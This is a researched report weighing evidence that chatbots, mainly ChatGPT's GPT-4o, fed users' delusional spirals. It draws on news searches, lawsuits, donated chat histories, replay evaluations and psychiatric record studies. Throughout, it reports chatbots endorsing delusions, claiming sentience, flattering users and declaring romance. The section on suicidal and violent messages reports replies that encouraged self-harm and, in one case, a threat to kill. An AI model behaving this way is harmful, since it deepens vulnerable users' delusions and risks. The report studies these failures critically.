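These checks can verify one case, but they don't find others. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal published the results of a search of about 96,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through shareable web links. Many of these links had ended up in online archives, which later led to privacy complaints.

Wall Street Journal reporters found "dozens of instances in recent months" in which ChatGPT made delusional or otherworldly claims to people who seemed to believe them, according to the article as quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*. In one exchange of several hundred messages, ChatGPT told a user they were a "Starseed" from the planet Lyra. In another, from late July, it predicted that the Antichrist would cause a financial collapse within two months.

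"Dozens" could mean anything from 24 to 99, which would be between 0.025% and 0.1% of the conversations. The collection contained only conversations that somebody had chosen to share, so it was not the "random assortment" that Landymore calls it in *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis*. People share chats that they find funny, useful or important. A man who believes he has received a warning about the Antichrist has a strong motive to spread it, whereas few people publish a chat about their tax return. That would make delusions look too common. But somebody who fears surveillance or feels ashamed may never share anything, which would make delusions look too rare. We can't tell from the shared chats alone which effect is larger.

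The reporters also had to infer what users believed from their messages. A prankster can sound sincere, and a shared link doesn't show the user's custom instructions. Reporters can verify a case much more easily after speaking to the user, as Hill and Freedman did with Brooks.

Still, this search could find people in the middle of a spiral, who seldom complain. It also found the behavior in conversations unrelated to Brooks or his mathematics, so he was not the only user affected.

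The newspaper's later awards entry, Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, makes the broader claim that longer conversations made a chatbot more likely to steer someone into a delusion. But the delusions may instead have made the conversations longer, which could also explain the similar pattern that Moore and colleagues found.

### The New York Times count

In an article that Telegraph India reprinted in early 2026, New York Times reporters said they had documented more than 50 psychological crises linked to chatbot conversations since the previous year. A few months earlier, Nolan had cited an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of delusional spirals.

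The two counts used different definitions, and publicity brings cases to light, so the difference between them doesn't show that cases tripled. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man named James who read the Times article about Brooks while he was still convinced that he had to rescue his chatbot. He recognized himself in it and contacted the Human Line Project, the support group that Brooks had helped to found. Without the article, he might never have appeared in anyone's count. His story also can't be an imitation of Brooks's, because his belief began before he read the article.

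The 50 cases show that such crises happen to a fair number of people, and reporters could use them to compare how the crises develop, but they can't be used to calculate a rate. The same article disclosed that the Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a reason to examine the newspaper's evidence carefully. In Brooks's case, Adler read the same chats independently.

### What the lawsuits allege

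On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, by suicide that April. Their claims included wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

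On November 6, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California. Four concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti, aged between 17 and 48. The plaintiffs in the other three, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Brooks, survived. Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) attributes involuntary hospital stays, debt and damaged careers to GPT-4o.

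Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. A spokesperson gave Canadian Lawyer a fuller statement, saying that the company trains ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm conversations down and guide people towards real-world support (*Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*).

Seven complaints are weaker evidence of a pattern than seven transcripts, because the same lawyers chose the cases and wrote the complaints. Their similar descriptions of ChatGPT may partly reflect shared drafting. Brooks's complaint alleges in one passage that OpenAI's conduct caused a "fatal injury" in California, although he is alive and lives in Canada. A footnote dates Adler's analysis to October 2024, seven months before the conversation it covers. These errors don't discredit the quoted messages, but they are a good reason to check a complaint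 against the underlying records.

### Discovery and dead users' messages

A party to a lawsuit can demand records that a reporter would have to ask for. In discovery, the stage before trial when the sides exchange evidence, each side can seek relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. The lawyers behind the November suits expect "terabytes of electronically stored data", according to their petition, which accompanies the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

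OpenAI might have to produce its own copy of the conversations, the exact model version and any warnings that its classifiers raised at the time. The most valuable evidence of the model's propensity may have little to do with any one plaintiff. OpenAI's internal tests and records of similar complaints could show whether the behavior was common, and its usage figures could provide the denominator for estimating a rate. OpenAI can object to requests that are too broad or that expose other users, and a judge may keep what it hands over confidential, so the lawyers might learn how common the flaw is while the public does not. The plaintiffs also have to hand over records, including medical histories that bear on what caused the harm.

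When a user has died, someone else must find his messages and speak for him. Relatives may be able to open his phone or account. Sophie Rottenberg's parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT after her suicide in 2025, and gave NPR a history of nearly 1,800 pages. With a history that long, reporters can look for times when the chatbot urged her to get help as well as times when it fell short. They can't learn from it what she would have done without the chatbot, and she could not consent to the release of her messages.

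A person harmed by a chatbot conversation may have no copy of it. Stein-Erik Soelberg, who believed that his mother was spying on him, killed her and then himself in August 2025. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that his estate and hers are suing OpenAI separately. Both estates allege that ChatGPT validated his delusions. But the conversations were his, and his mother's estate has no account of its own that contains them. It alleges that OpenAI declined to provide the full history, so it has had to work largely from videos Soelberg posted of his chats.

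### How each side uses the same chats

Even with a complete chat history, lawyers have to make their argument in a few pages. Brooks's lawyers chose a small number of messages from more than a million words. They reproduced some of them whole, so a reader can see that ChatGPT offered to help him write a "grounded, humble" explanation for his brother in the same message where it told him he wasn't delusional. A reader who saw only the worst sentence couldn't tell how the model mixed sensible advice with reassurance.

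OpenAI also selects which parts of the chats to cite. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, it argued that a "full reading" of Adam's chats showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it.

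OpenAI is right that reading the full chats is better than reading a handful of excerpts. But its figure of 100 needs context as much as the Raines' quotations do, including how many replies ChatGPT sent in total and what it wrote in the most dangerous conversations. ChatGPT could have referred Adam to a helpline a hundred times and still have given him the encouragement that his parents allege. Neither the excerpts nor the full chats can prove by themselves whether ChatGPT caused his death. Adam's suicidal thoughts before he first used ChatGPT show that he was already at risk, but ChatGPT could have increased that risk or made no difference.

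### What the courts have decided so far

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered that 12 California cases, including those of Brooks and the Raines, be coordinated before one judge to avoid duplicate work and conflicting rulings. OpenAI supported coordination, while Matthew Raine and the executor for Soelberg's mother opposed it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases, perhaps because the plaintiffs had listed another case that Murphy declined to include. Murphy also paused the cases until a coordination judge took over. The two sides still had to discuss unfinished discovery requests, but they could not file motions to enforce them.

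Two court decisions in April 2026 are less significant than they sound. A federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that he found too little overlap with the state litigation to justify waiting for it. In a different case, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had fueled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A judge can order this kind of emergency measure against a possible danger long before deciding whether the allegations are true.

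*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by late July and that lawyers had told the court to expect 50 or more. On August 4, MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' case against OpenAI and Microsoft. The coordinated litigation was still getting organized and could go on for years. None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT caused a death or a delusion, or whether GPT-4o was defective.

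## Nineteen donated chat histories: the Human Line Project and the Stanford study

Users can donate their chat records directly, while getting them through a lawsuit can take years. Between September 2025 and January 2026, a Stanford-led team recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them, and the resulting study used 19 chat histories. Many of the donors came from the Human Line Project, whose support group Allan Brooks had helped found.

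### The Human Line Project

Etienne Brisson, a 25-year-old from Quebec, founded the Human Line Project, an advocacy organization, in the summer of 2025, according to Futurism. It also runs the support group, which Brooks helps to moderate. He describes the group as a safety net for people after a crisis and a way to get others out of one. Its moderators and members say they have helped several users on the verge of a breakdown avoid one.

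The group began as a handful of people chatting with each other, according to WAER (2026). Others found it through Reddit or a Google form for submitting their stories. In 2025, Futurism counted more than two dozen active members in the group chat and over 50 submissions to the form. By January 2026, the group had around 200 members, according to Michigan Public. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* later described Brooks spending his week taking in a few new members.

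The 50 submissions and the 200 members measure different things. Each submission is one person's report, but the members include friends and relatives, so a single delusional spiral may add several members. Someone who filled in the form may also never join. As with the New York Times count, some of the growth may reflect publicity.

Many of the members' stories involve ChatGPT, but some involve Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, according to NPR (2026). ChatGPT has the most users, so one would expect more stories about it even if all three chatbots were equally risky. To find out whether ChatGPT is worse, someone would have to compare its share of the stories with its share of use. Even that comparison could mislead, because most of the publicity has been about ChatGPT and its users may be more likely to recognize themselves in it.

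The group is more useful as a source of transcripts. Many members have come out of their spirals, still have access to their accounts, and can decide for themselves whether to share their chats.

### What the 19 people donated

Moore and colleagues also recruited people whose stories had appeared in widely read news articles. Some of the 19 may therefore be among the 50-odd crises the New York Times counted, so adding the two numbers could count some people twice.

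The 19 histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One person donated 121,415 messages, almost a third of the total, while five people donated a single conversation each, the shortest of which had 125 messages. The longest conversation had 5,067 messages, but the median had only 14, so even these users had many short and probably ordinary chats.

Eleven people sent data exports, most of which record when each message was written and which model wrote it. Eight sent Word or PDF files, from which the researchers could not identify the model. Word files are also easy to edit, so they are weaker evidence that an exchange took place.

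ChatGPT's exports store each conversation as a tree, with a new branch whenever the user edits a message or asks for another reply. The researchers kept only one branch per conversation, normally the one marked as current. If a user regenerated an answer five times before getting one he liked, the data would therefore show only the last answer, as if it had been the first. The researchers also omitted hidden messages, such as system instructions, which can affect the replies.

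Software replaced names and other identifying details before the analysis, and the researchers did not publish the full histories. The Hustle notes that OpenAI and Google helped fund the work. Their support included credits for using their models and a gift from OpenAI.

### Labeling the messages

An annotation code is a defined label, such as "chatbot claims to be sentient", that applies to a single message. The researchers drafted 53 codes and cut them to 28, of which 18 describe chatbot messages and 10 describe user messages.

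A user message counts as delusional only if the user seems to really believe something impossible or extremely implausible. Fiction, jokes and hypothetical remarks don't count, and neither do widely held beliefs such as astrology or the common religions. This definition is hard to apply to people who role-play with a chatbot. One of the 19 users began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

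The researchers used a language model to label the 391,562 messages because there were too many to check by hand against 28 definitions. The model received the definition of a code, one message, and the messages just before it for context. It had to explain its decision, quote the relevant words and return a score from 0 to 10. The researchers treated the code as present if the score reached 7, or 9 for some codes.

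To check these labels, seven of the researchers read 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. For each code, the sample had 10 messages the model had flagged and 10 drawn at random. Three people judged each message, and the majority decided.

The model and the human majority gave the same answer for 436 of the 560 messages, or 77.9%. This sounds better than it is, because two careless annotators would also agree fairly often by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

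κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here the model answered yes for 53.4% of the messages, and people did for 34.1%. If both had given these answers at random, they would have agreed on 0.534 × 0.341 + 0.466 × 0.659 ≈ 48.9% of messages. Kappa is then (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or .566 without rounding. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the model got a little more than halfway from chance to perfection.

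Agreement among the human annotators was not much higher, with a kappa of .613, calculated with a version of the formula for more than two annotators. They had all helped write the paper and knew the codes well, so their disagreements probably come from the subject itself, since reasonable people can differ over whether a sentence about cosmic resonance is a delusion or a metaphor.

Agreement also varied greatly between codes, and the preprint is inconsistent about which were worst. For the code that marks a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, kappa is only .08 in the text but .25 in the appendix, which also lists values at or near zero for two other codes. Each code had only 20 test messages, so one or two judgments can change these values a lot.

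The model's errors were mostly from applying codes too often. Among the 280 messages drawn at random, the model applied the code being checked to 49, and people applied it to 25. On average, the model probably labeled about twice as many messages as people would have. The researchers recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for a person to read.

### Delusions, sentience and flattery

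The table shows how common six of the codes were and how often people confirmed the model's labels in the test. The percentages are averages over the 19 users, so the person with 121,415 messages counts the same as the one with 125.

| Annotation code | Share of messages | Flagged test messages that people confirmed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 | .40 |
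| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 | .49 |
| Chatbot claims or implies it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 | .89 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% of chatbot messages | 11 of 12 | .90 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 | .24 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% of chatbot messages | 5 of 14 | .25 |

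The figure for sentience is the most trustworthy of the large ones because claims like "I feel" are easy to recognize, and the model was hardly ever wrong about them. About one chatbot message in five contained such a claim, and all but one of the 19 histories had at least five.

The 15.5% figure for users' delusions is much less certain. People rejected the model's label on 4 of the 12 test messages it had flagged, but found delusions in 2 of the 8 it had not flagged. The true share could be lower or higher, and 20 messages are far too few to correct the estimate. The claim that chatbots ascribed grand significance to users in 37.5% of their messages is even less reliable. People confirmed fewer than a third of those labels and hardly agreed with each other about what counts.

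Moore and colleagues also report that the chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. This includes messages that encourage the user, as well as the 36.3% of messages that restate what the user has just written to show understanding. Therapists and help desk workers do the same on purpose. The 70% figure describes the tone of these chats well enough, but it doesn't measure how many messages did anyone harm.

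The 19 users' stories overlap a good deal. Nine developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and AI sentience was a main theme for nine. Six invented rituals, four believed they had supernatural powers, and three felt that somebody was watching them. Fifteen expressed romantic interest in the chatbot in at least five messages each.

### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

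The researchers checked the most dangerous messages more carefully. Two of them read every user message that the model had labeled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed the label for 69 of the 81 messages labeled suicidal, but for only 82 of the 133 labeled violent.

After the 69 suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After the 82 violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%.

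These percentages are based on little data. Even if the 69 suicidal messages were independent of each other, the 9.9% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 20%, and they are not independent. Only three users wrote five or more suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more violent ones, so one user's messages from a single night could shift the results considerably.

The labels for the chatbot's replies are also less reliable than those for the users' messages, because nobody checked all of them by hand. In the test, people confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that the model had flagged as facilitating violence, and the same number for self-harm. One rejected message was about resurrecting people, and it wasn't clear that the user was supposed to die. The model's flags may be more accurate right after a user has threatened somebody, since real cases are more likely then,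 but the sample is too small to tell.

One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first and told him that if he still wanted to burn them after that, he should do it with her beside him. This exchange alone shows that a deployed chatbot encouraged a threat of murder, which is serious even if it is rare. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

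### Romance and long conversations

Romantic messages predicted much longer conversations. For each code, Moore and colleagues fitted the line

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ · x + β₂ · f

where x is 1 if the current message has the code and 0 otherwise, and f is the fraction of the conversation that is already over. Raising e to the power β₁ gives the ratio of the remaining lengths with and without the code. For romantic messages, from the user or the chatbot, the ratio was more than 2.

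The formula can't show that a declaration of love keeps the user typing. Halfway through a conversation of 1,000 messages, 500 remain, compared with 50 in a conversation of 100. If romance turns up more in long conversations, β₁ will be large even if no romantic message ever made anyone stay. The formula also has no term for the individual user, so a few people who both flirted with the chatbot and talked to it for hours about everything could produce much of the result.

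A related finding has a similar weakness. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The usual rate is an average over all the messages, including those in chats about work or recipes, so some of the 7.4-fold difference must arise because romantic messages come in bunches. Still, a developer could prevent its chatbot from answering a declaration of love with one of its own, and the researchers recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic interest at all.

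### What is missing without a comparison group

All 19 users said they had been harmed. The study describes what happened in some bad cases better than any earlier work, but it doesn't include heavy users who were unharmed.

Suppose researchers collected the histories of 19 other people who had chatted just as much and were fine. If those people's chatbots had claimed to be sentient in 2% of messages, the study's 21.2% would look like a warning sign. If the figure were 20%, sentience claims could hardly explain why some people spiral and others don't. The available data fit either possibility. Moore and colleagues accept this limit. They don't suggest that their codes can separate delusional chats from others, and several of the codes describe behavior that also occurs in harmless chats.

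The study can't show how common delusional spirals are either, because it doesn't include a count of all the users who could have had one. GPT-4o wrote most of the messages that can be traced to a specific model, but it was also ChatGPT's default model for much of the period, which may explain its share. Only one of the 19 users mainly used GPT-5. The researchers found flattery and delusions in GPT-5's messages too, but say they have too little data to compare the models.

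Choosing the worst passages makes a model look even worse. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *DelusionEval*, using 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the donated histories of 18 of the users. They selected excerpts in which the chatbot had done something like endorsing a delusion. At each user message, they gave a model the original conversation up to that point and had it write a new reply. GPT-4o's new replies scored 50.3% on the delusional codes, compared with 86.2% for the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had also written.

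A gap like this is to be expected. If a model endorses a delusion half the time at a certain point in a conversation, people looking for examples will pick the conversations in which it did, but it will do so again in only half of the replays. Selection may not explain the whole gap, though. Moore and colleagues point out that the original chats may have included system prompts and memories that the replay lacked, so the replay may understate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

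The replay also allows a fairer comparison between models, because each answers the same messages. GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored 15.6% on the delusional codes. But newer models were not always better, since GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%.

When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the excerpt, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This suggests that length itself contributes to the failures, regardless of why the conversation became long. The comparison is imperfect because only excerpts from late in a conversation have 350 earlier messages, and these may have been harder to begin with.

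### Who drives the delusion

A skeptic could accept everything so far and still argue that the users would have become delusional anyway, and that the chatbot's replies merely reflected what they wrote.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested this with histories from 19 users, drawn from the same support group and from contacts in the media. They started from the software's labels, under which 15.3% of all user messages and 28.6% of all chatbot messages endorsed a delusion. Chatbot messages tend to be longer, which leaves more room for a sentence that counts as an endorsement, so the difference doesn't mean that the chatbots were more prone to endorsing delusions.

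The researchers rule out the ideal test, an experiment that gives some people a flattering chatbot and others a skeptical one, as unethical. Instead, they test whether a chatbot's past messages help predict what the user writes next, beyond what the user's own past messages already predict. Economists call this Granger causality. It requires the supposed cause to come before its effect, but that order alone does not prove influence.

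Their model treats each delusional message as a push that fades. The log-odds that a user's next message endorses a delusion are

α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂

where α is the user's starting level, z₁ is the accumulated push from the chatbot's delusional messages and z₂ is the push from the user's own. Each new delusional message raises the relevant z, which then shrinks by a constant factor every turn. The β values turn these pushes into changes in the odds. A second equation of the same form predicts the chatbot's messages.

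| Influence | Strength (β) | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

A β of 1.25 means that a push of size 1, before it fades, multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 3.5. The user's effect on the chatbot is much stronger at first than the chatbot's effect on the user, but it fades so fast that it is the weaker of the two after about two turns. Neither effect lasts long, but a spiral keeps going in this model because new delusional messages arrive before the old pushes have faded, so the pushes add up.

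Over whole conversations, the largest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Users tended to introduce the sudden jumps, and the chatbot then continued in the same direction. This fits how Claude and Gemini went along with Brooks's discovery when they took over his conversation.

When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their statistical model, it predicted the messages significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom), a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. But with some 390,000 messages, even a modest dependence would be statistically significant, and such a dependence could also arise in two other ways.

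The more obvious one is a shared topic. Suppose a man spends a sleepless night discussing his theory of time travel with a chatbot. Both write delusional messages for hours, so each one's messages help predict the other's, even if he would have written the same things in a notebook. Including his own earlier messages in the model accounts for some of this, but probably not all of it.

The labeling may also have created some of the pattern. The software labeled each message using the three before it as context. If the chatbot had just announced a cosmic mission and the user answered "yes, exactly", the software could flag the user's reply because of the announcement, making it look as if the chatbot had influenced the user.

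The skeptic's position is therefore now harder to hold, though still possible. On their website, Mehta and colleagues call the results "consistent with" feedback loops, which seems about right. In the paper's abstract, they go further and call the results the first quantitative evidence that such loops can form. If a chatbot's earlier messages are what most strongly sustains its later ones, a developer could try to interrupt that pattern without resolving the skeptic's doubts or knowing how much the user believes.

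### Interviews with nine users

Chat logs show what people typed, but much of a crisis happens outside the chat. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral.

Many of the users had begun with practical tasks. One described the chatbot as "a resource tool" that later became a place for "some emotional venting". Others worked with it on technical projects or grand theories, and its constant approval sometimes made it seem like an intellectual authority. Several came to believe it was sentient or alive, and some formed romantic attachments they hadn't been looking for. These accounts make it less likely that all of the users had turned to the chatbot to confirm beliefs they already held.

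Some users then acted on their beliefs by publicizing their work, contacting outsiders or trying to get patents. They also described lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships, which may never appear in a chat history.

The interviews rely on memory, and people who now think a chatbot misled them may remember themselves as more sensible than they were. The nine participants also volunteered and chose to describe their experience as a spiral, so they can't represent everyone who had one. A transcript can correct some of this, since it shows whether the first conversations really were about work. The two kinds of evidence are most useful together, and SPIRALS, the research group behind these studies, now asks people for an account of what happened and, if they are willing, the transcripts.

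Neither kind can show when someone became ill. Lost sleep, for example, can help bring on a manic episode, but it can also be an early sign that one has started. Moore and colleagues had no official diagnoses for their 19 users and no record of their later mental health.

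## Evidence from hospital and clinic records

Doctors who admit a patient with delusions ask when he last slept, what drugs he takes, and whether he or his relatives have been ill before. Their notes therefore contain much of what the donated chats lacked, including a diagnosis and sometimes an account of the following months, but they seldom contain the conversation with the chatbot.

### What the notes add and leave out

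Doctors ask about lost sleep, stimulants and cannabis because each can contribute to psychosis. They can also look for a physical illness, and they have met the patient they diagnose.

Clinical notes contain much less information about the chatbot than about the patient. A doctor might write that a patient feels ChatGPT has confirmed his mission, which could refer to one polite reply or to weeks of encouragement. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review on patients who consult language models, points out that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they told it. A note may name the product but not the model version, and it carries the date of the visit, which can be weeks after the conversation. Clinical records are therefore better evidence that someone came to harm than of how often a model misbehaves.

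### The case of Ms. A

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had both the medical history and the chatbot messages of one patient. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) call her Ms. A in *You're Not Crazy*. People who know her might still recognize her from her age, her work in medicine and her brother's profession. She was 26 and understood how language models work. She took an antidepressant, as well as a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and had never had psychosis or mania.

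After 36 hours awake on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. During another sleepless night, she pressed it to "unlock" information about him. The chatbot responded with a warning that it could never replace him, but it also listed traces of him online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and certain that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions resolved with medication, and she went home after seven days.

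She relapsed three months later. By then her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic drug and restarted the stimulant, she had slept little while traveling, and she was again having long conversations with ChatGPT. Because so much had changed at once, we can't tell from the relapse which changes mattered. ChatGPT had also switched to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues write that the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement. She could evidently become delusional without a flattering chatbot, at least after a first episode.

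The first episode is better evidence against the chatbot. Joseph Pierre told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that she had not believed she could reach her brother before that night: "There was no precursor." He may be right about the belief, but her prompt had asked the chatbot to unlock what she was "supposed to find", which suggests she already felt that her brother had left something for her. That feeling could have come from grief, a game or the start of her illness.

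### Other published cases

A Danish case has fewer competing explanations. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He started using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then moved on to personal matters. Over eight weeks he became severely manic and believed he had found a way to predict the stock market and that it would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Doctors found no drug use or physical illness. Seven months after leaving the hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

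Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It does, but first manic episodes often occur in early adulthood anyway, sometimes in people with no family history of bipolar disorder. Mania also makes people sleep less and throw themselves into projects, so part of the intense chatbot use may have been an early symptom.

Drugs complicate some of the other cases. In *Machine madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) report AI psychosis alongside substance-induced psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* treats the chatbot as one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause. Doctors publish cases that strike them as unusual, so even a long list of case reports can't show how common such cases are.

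### A search of Danish psychiatric notes

Searching every patient's notes provides a denominator. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard did this for the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which cover about 1.4 million residents. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, describes how they proceeded:

- They took more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025.
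- They searched for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", plus twenty misspellings such as "ChatGBT", which they got by asking ChatGPT how people mistype its name.
- The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read these notes independently, then discussed any disagreements until they reached a consensus.
- They identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences.

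Delusions got worse in 11 of the 38 patients. Six had suicidal thoughts or asked about methods of self-injury, and five used chatbots to fixate on calories. The notes also described benefits for 32 patients, who used chatbots to learn about their symptoms, talk through problems or feel less lonely.

Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. For a patient to be counted, the patient had to mention the chatbot, a clinician had to write it down, and the note had to contain one of the search terms. If each of these happened half the time, the search would have found one case in eight, and the true number would be about 300. If each happened 90% of the time, the true number would be about 52. Nobody has measured how often any of the three happens, and clinicians in the region don't routinely ask about chatbots.

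The researchers acknowledge that some of the 38 patients might have become worse anyway. Notes about harmful use became more frequent over the period, but Østergaard attributes part of this increase to greater staff awareness.

### The Vanderbilt study

Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville after clinicians there noticed more patients with delusions related to AI. They published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* on October 7, 2026. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 17 of the cases (61%) involved a first episode of psychosis.

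*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that 215,712 patients received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. The researchers searched these patients' records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and kept only patients diagnosed with psychosis, which left 73 people. According to the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters read the notes and sorted the patients into three groups. The numbers of first episodes can be calculated from percentages in a Russian summary by Лищук (2026), *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*.

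| Group | Patients | In their first episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis (chatbot use worsened symptoms) | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |
| Delusions about AI without documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |

The 28 patients with AI psychosis are 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care, or about one in 7,700. Many people seek care for problems other than psychosis, so the share among patients with psychosis must be higher. The share among chatbot users is unknown.

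The chatbot also did not necessarily trigger a patient's first episode. Using four roles that John Torous distinguishes, the raters judged the chatbot an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst of new symptoms in three and a co-author in one. So they considered it the trigger in at most three of the 17 first episodes. Someone can have symptoms for months before seeing a doctor, so an illness that is new to the hospital may have begun before the chatbot use.

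Sheffield's explanation is that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. This is plausible, but the patients with AI psychosis were also younger, and doctors may question someone in a first episode more thoroughly about the preceding weeks. In addition, if just one of the 17 had had an earlier episode, the difference from the third group would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

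Twenty-four of the 28 cases appeared after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy. About 16 would have appeared after the release if cases had been spread evenly, since those months make up 57% of the study period. But more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had heard more about the problem. Only 15 of the 28 cases matched the search term "ChatGPT", so the evidence linking the cases to GPT-4o is mainly their timing. The study also covers a single medical center, and nobody had clinically validated its rating system.

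The Danish rate of 0.07% (38 of 54,000) is about five times Vanderbilt's 0.013%, but it includes suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. The 11 patients with worsened delusions are 0.02% of the Danish total, which is close to Vanderbilt's rate given such small numbers and different search terms. The 0.07% figure matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of ChatGPT users with signs of psychosis or mania only by coincidence.

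### What clinicians told reporters

The New York Times interviewed more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, and over 30 of them described emergencies such as psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to Telegraph India. Sheffield described a woman with no history of mental illness who asked ChatGPT about a major purchase. It validated her worries for days, until she was convinced that businesses were conspiring to have the government investigate her. Adam Alghalith, a doctor at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, recalled a depressed young man whose chatbot first told him how to get help but, after he kept pushing, eventually told him that his suicidal thoughts were reasonable.

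These interviews show that clinicians in several parts of the United States had encountered the problem. The 30% figure can't be generalized to all clinicians, because those with a disturbing case have more reason to talk to a reporter. Many of the clinicians also described benefits, such as patients understanding their diagnoses better.

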